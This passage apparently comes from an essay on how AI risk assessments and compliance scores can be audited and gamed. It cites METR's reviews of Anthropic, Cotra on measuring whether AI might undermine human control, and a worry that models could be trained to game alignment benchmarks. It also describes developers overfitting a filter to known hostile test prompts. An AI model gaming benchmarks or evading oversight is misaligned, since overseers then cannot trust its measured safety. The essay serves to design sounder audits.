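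Readers can't check most of this themselves. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR lists which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

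METR's work also provides the best evidence that documents have value. In an earlier review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR could reach this conclusion because Anthropic had written down its reasoning, and a rating of "very low" alone would have been much harder to criticise.

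An assessor with access still needs to know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. This is less of a problem for System A, because its assessor can count wrongful refunds, and both the retailer and the assessor can recognise one.

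### When the score becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. BP had a similar problem. The Baker panel found that the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from fires and explosions. But a manager can learn little from a drop in slips and falls about whether a tower is about to overflow with fuel.

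Composite scores are especially vulnerable to being raised through paperwork, because a team can choose whichever component is easiest to improve. System B has a score of 65 and needs 67 for release. Suppose its unmet legal requirements include registering the system, signing the EU declaration of conformity and completing the technical documentation. Meeting these three of the 21 requirements would raise its compliance score by about 14 points and its composite score by 2.1, to 67.1. The company could then release the screener without changing how the system treats applicants.

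Raising the effectiveness of the screener's safeguards from 75 to 82 would also add 2.1 points. That might take months of testing and retraining, while a competent compliance officer could probably finish the documents in a few weeks. A manager with a launch date would be tempted to choose the documents, which would raise the score without anyone lying.

Targets can be useful. Stelling and colleagues argue that public ratings can push companies to improve, and that when one company makes a commitment, it is harder for rivals to claim that the same commitment is impractical. But they acknowledge that a rating may encourage companies to make strong promises mainly for their reputation. A target works well when the easiest way to raise the score is also a good way to reduce harm. A designer can check this before launching a scheme by asking the teams it will cover how they would quickly gain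 five points.

Replacing documents with tests makes gaming harder but doesn't prevent it. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. System A's developers could game the test of its filter more crudely. If they know the 200 hostile prompts that the assessor uses, they can add phrases from those prompts to the filter until it blocks all of them. The effectiveness score would rise to 100, even if fraudsters who worded their requests differently succeeded as often as before.

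The assessor can catch a filter that works much better on familiar prompts by keeping some prompts secret and writing new ones for each test. If the filter stops 95% of the familiar prompts but only 45% of the new ones, the effectiveness score should be 45.
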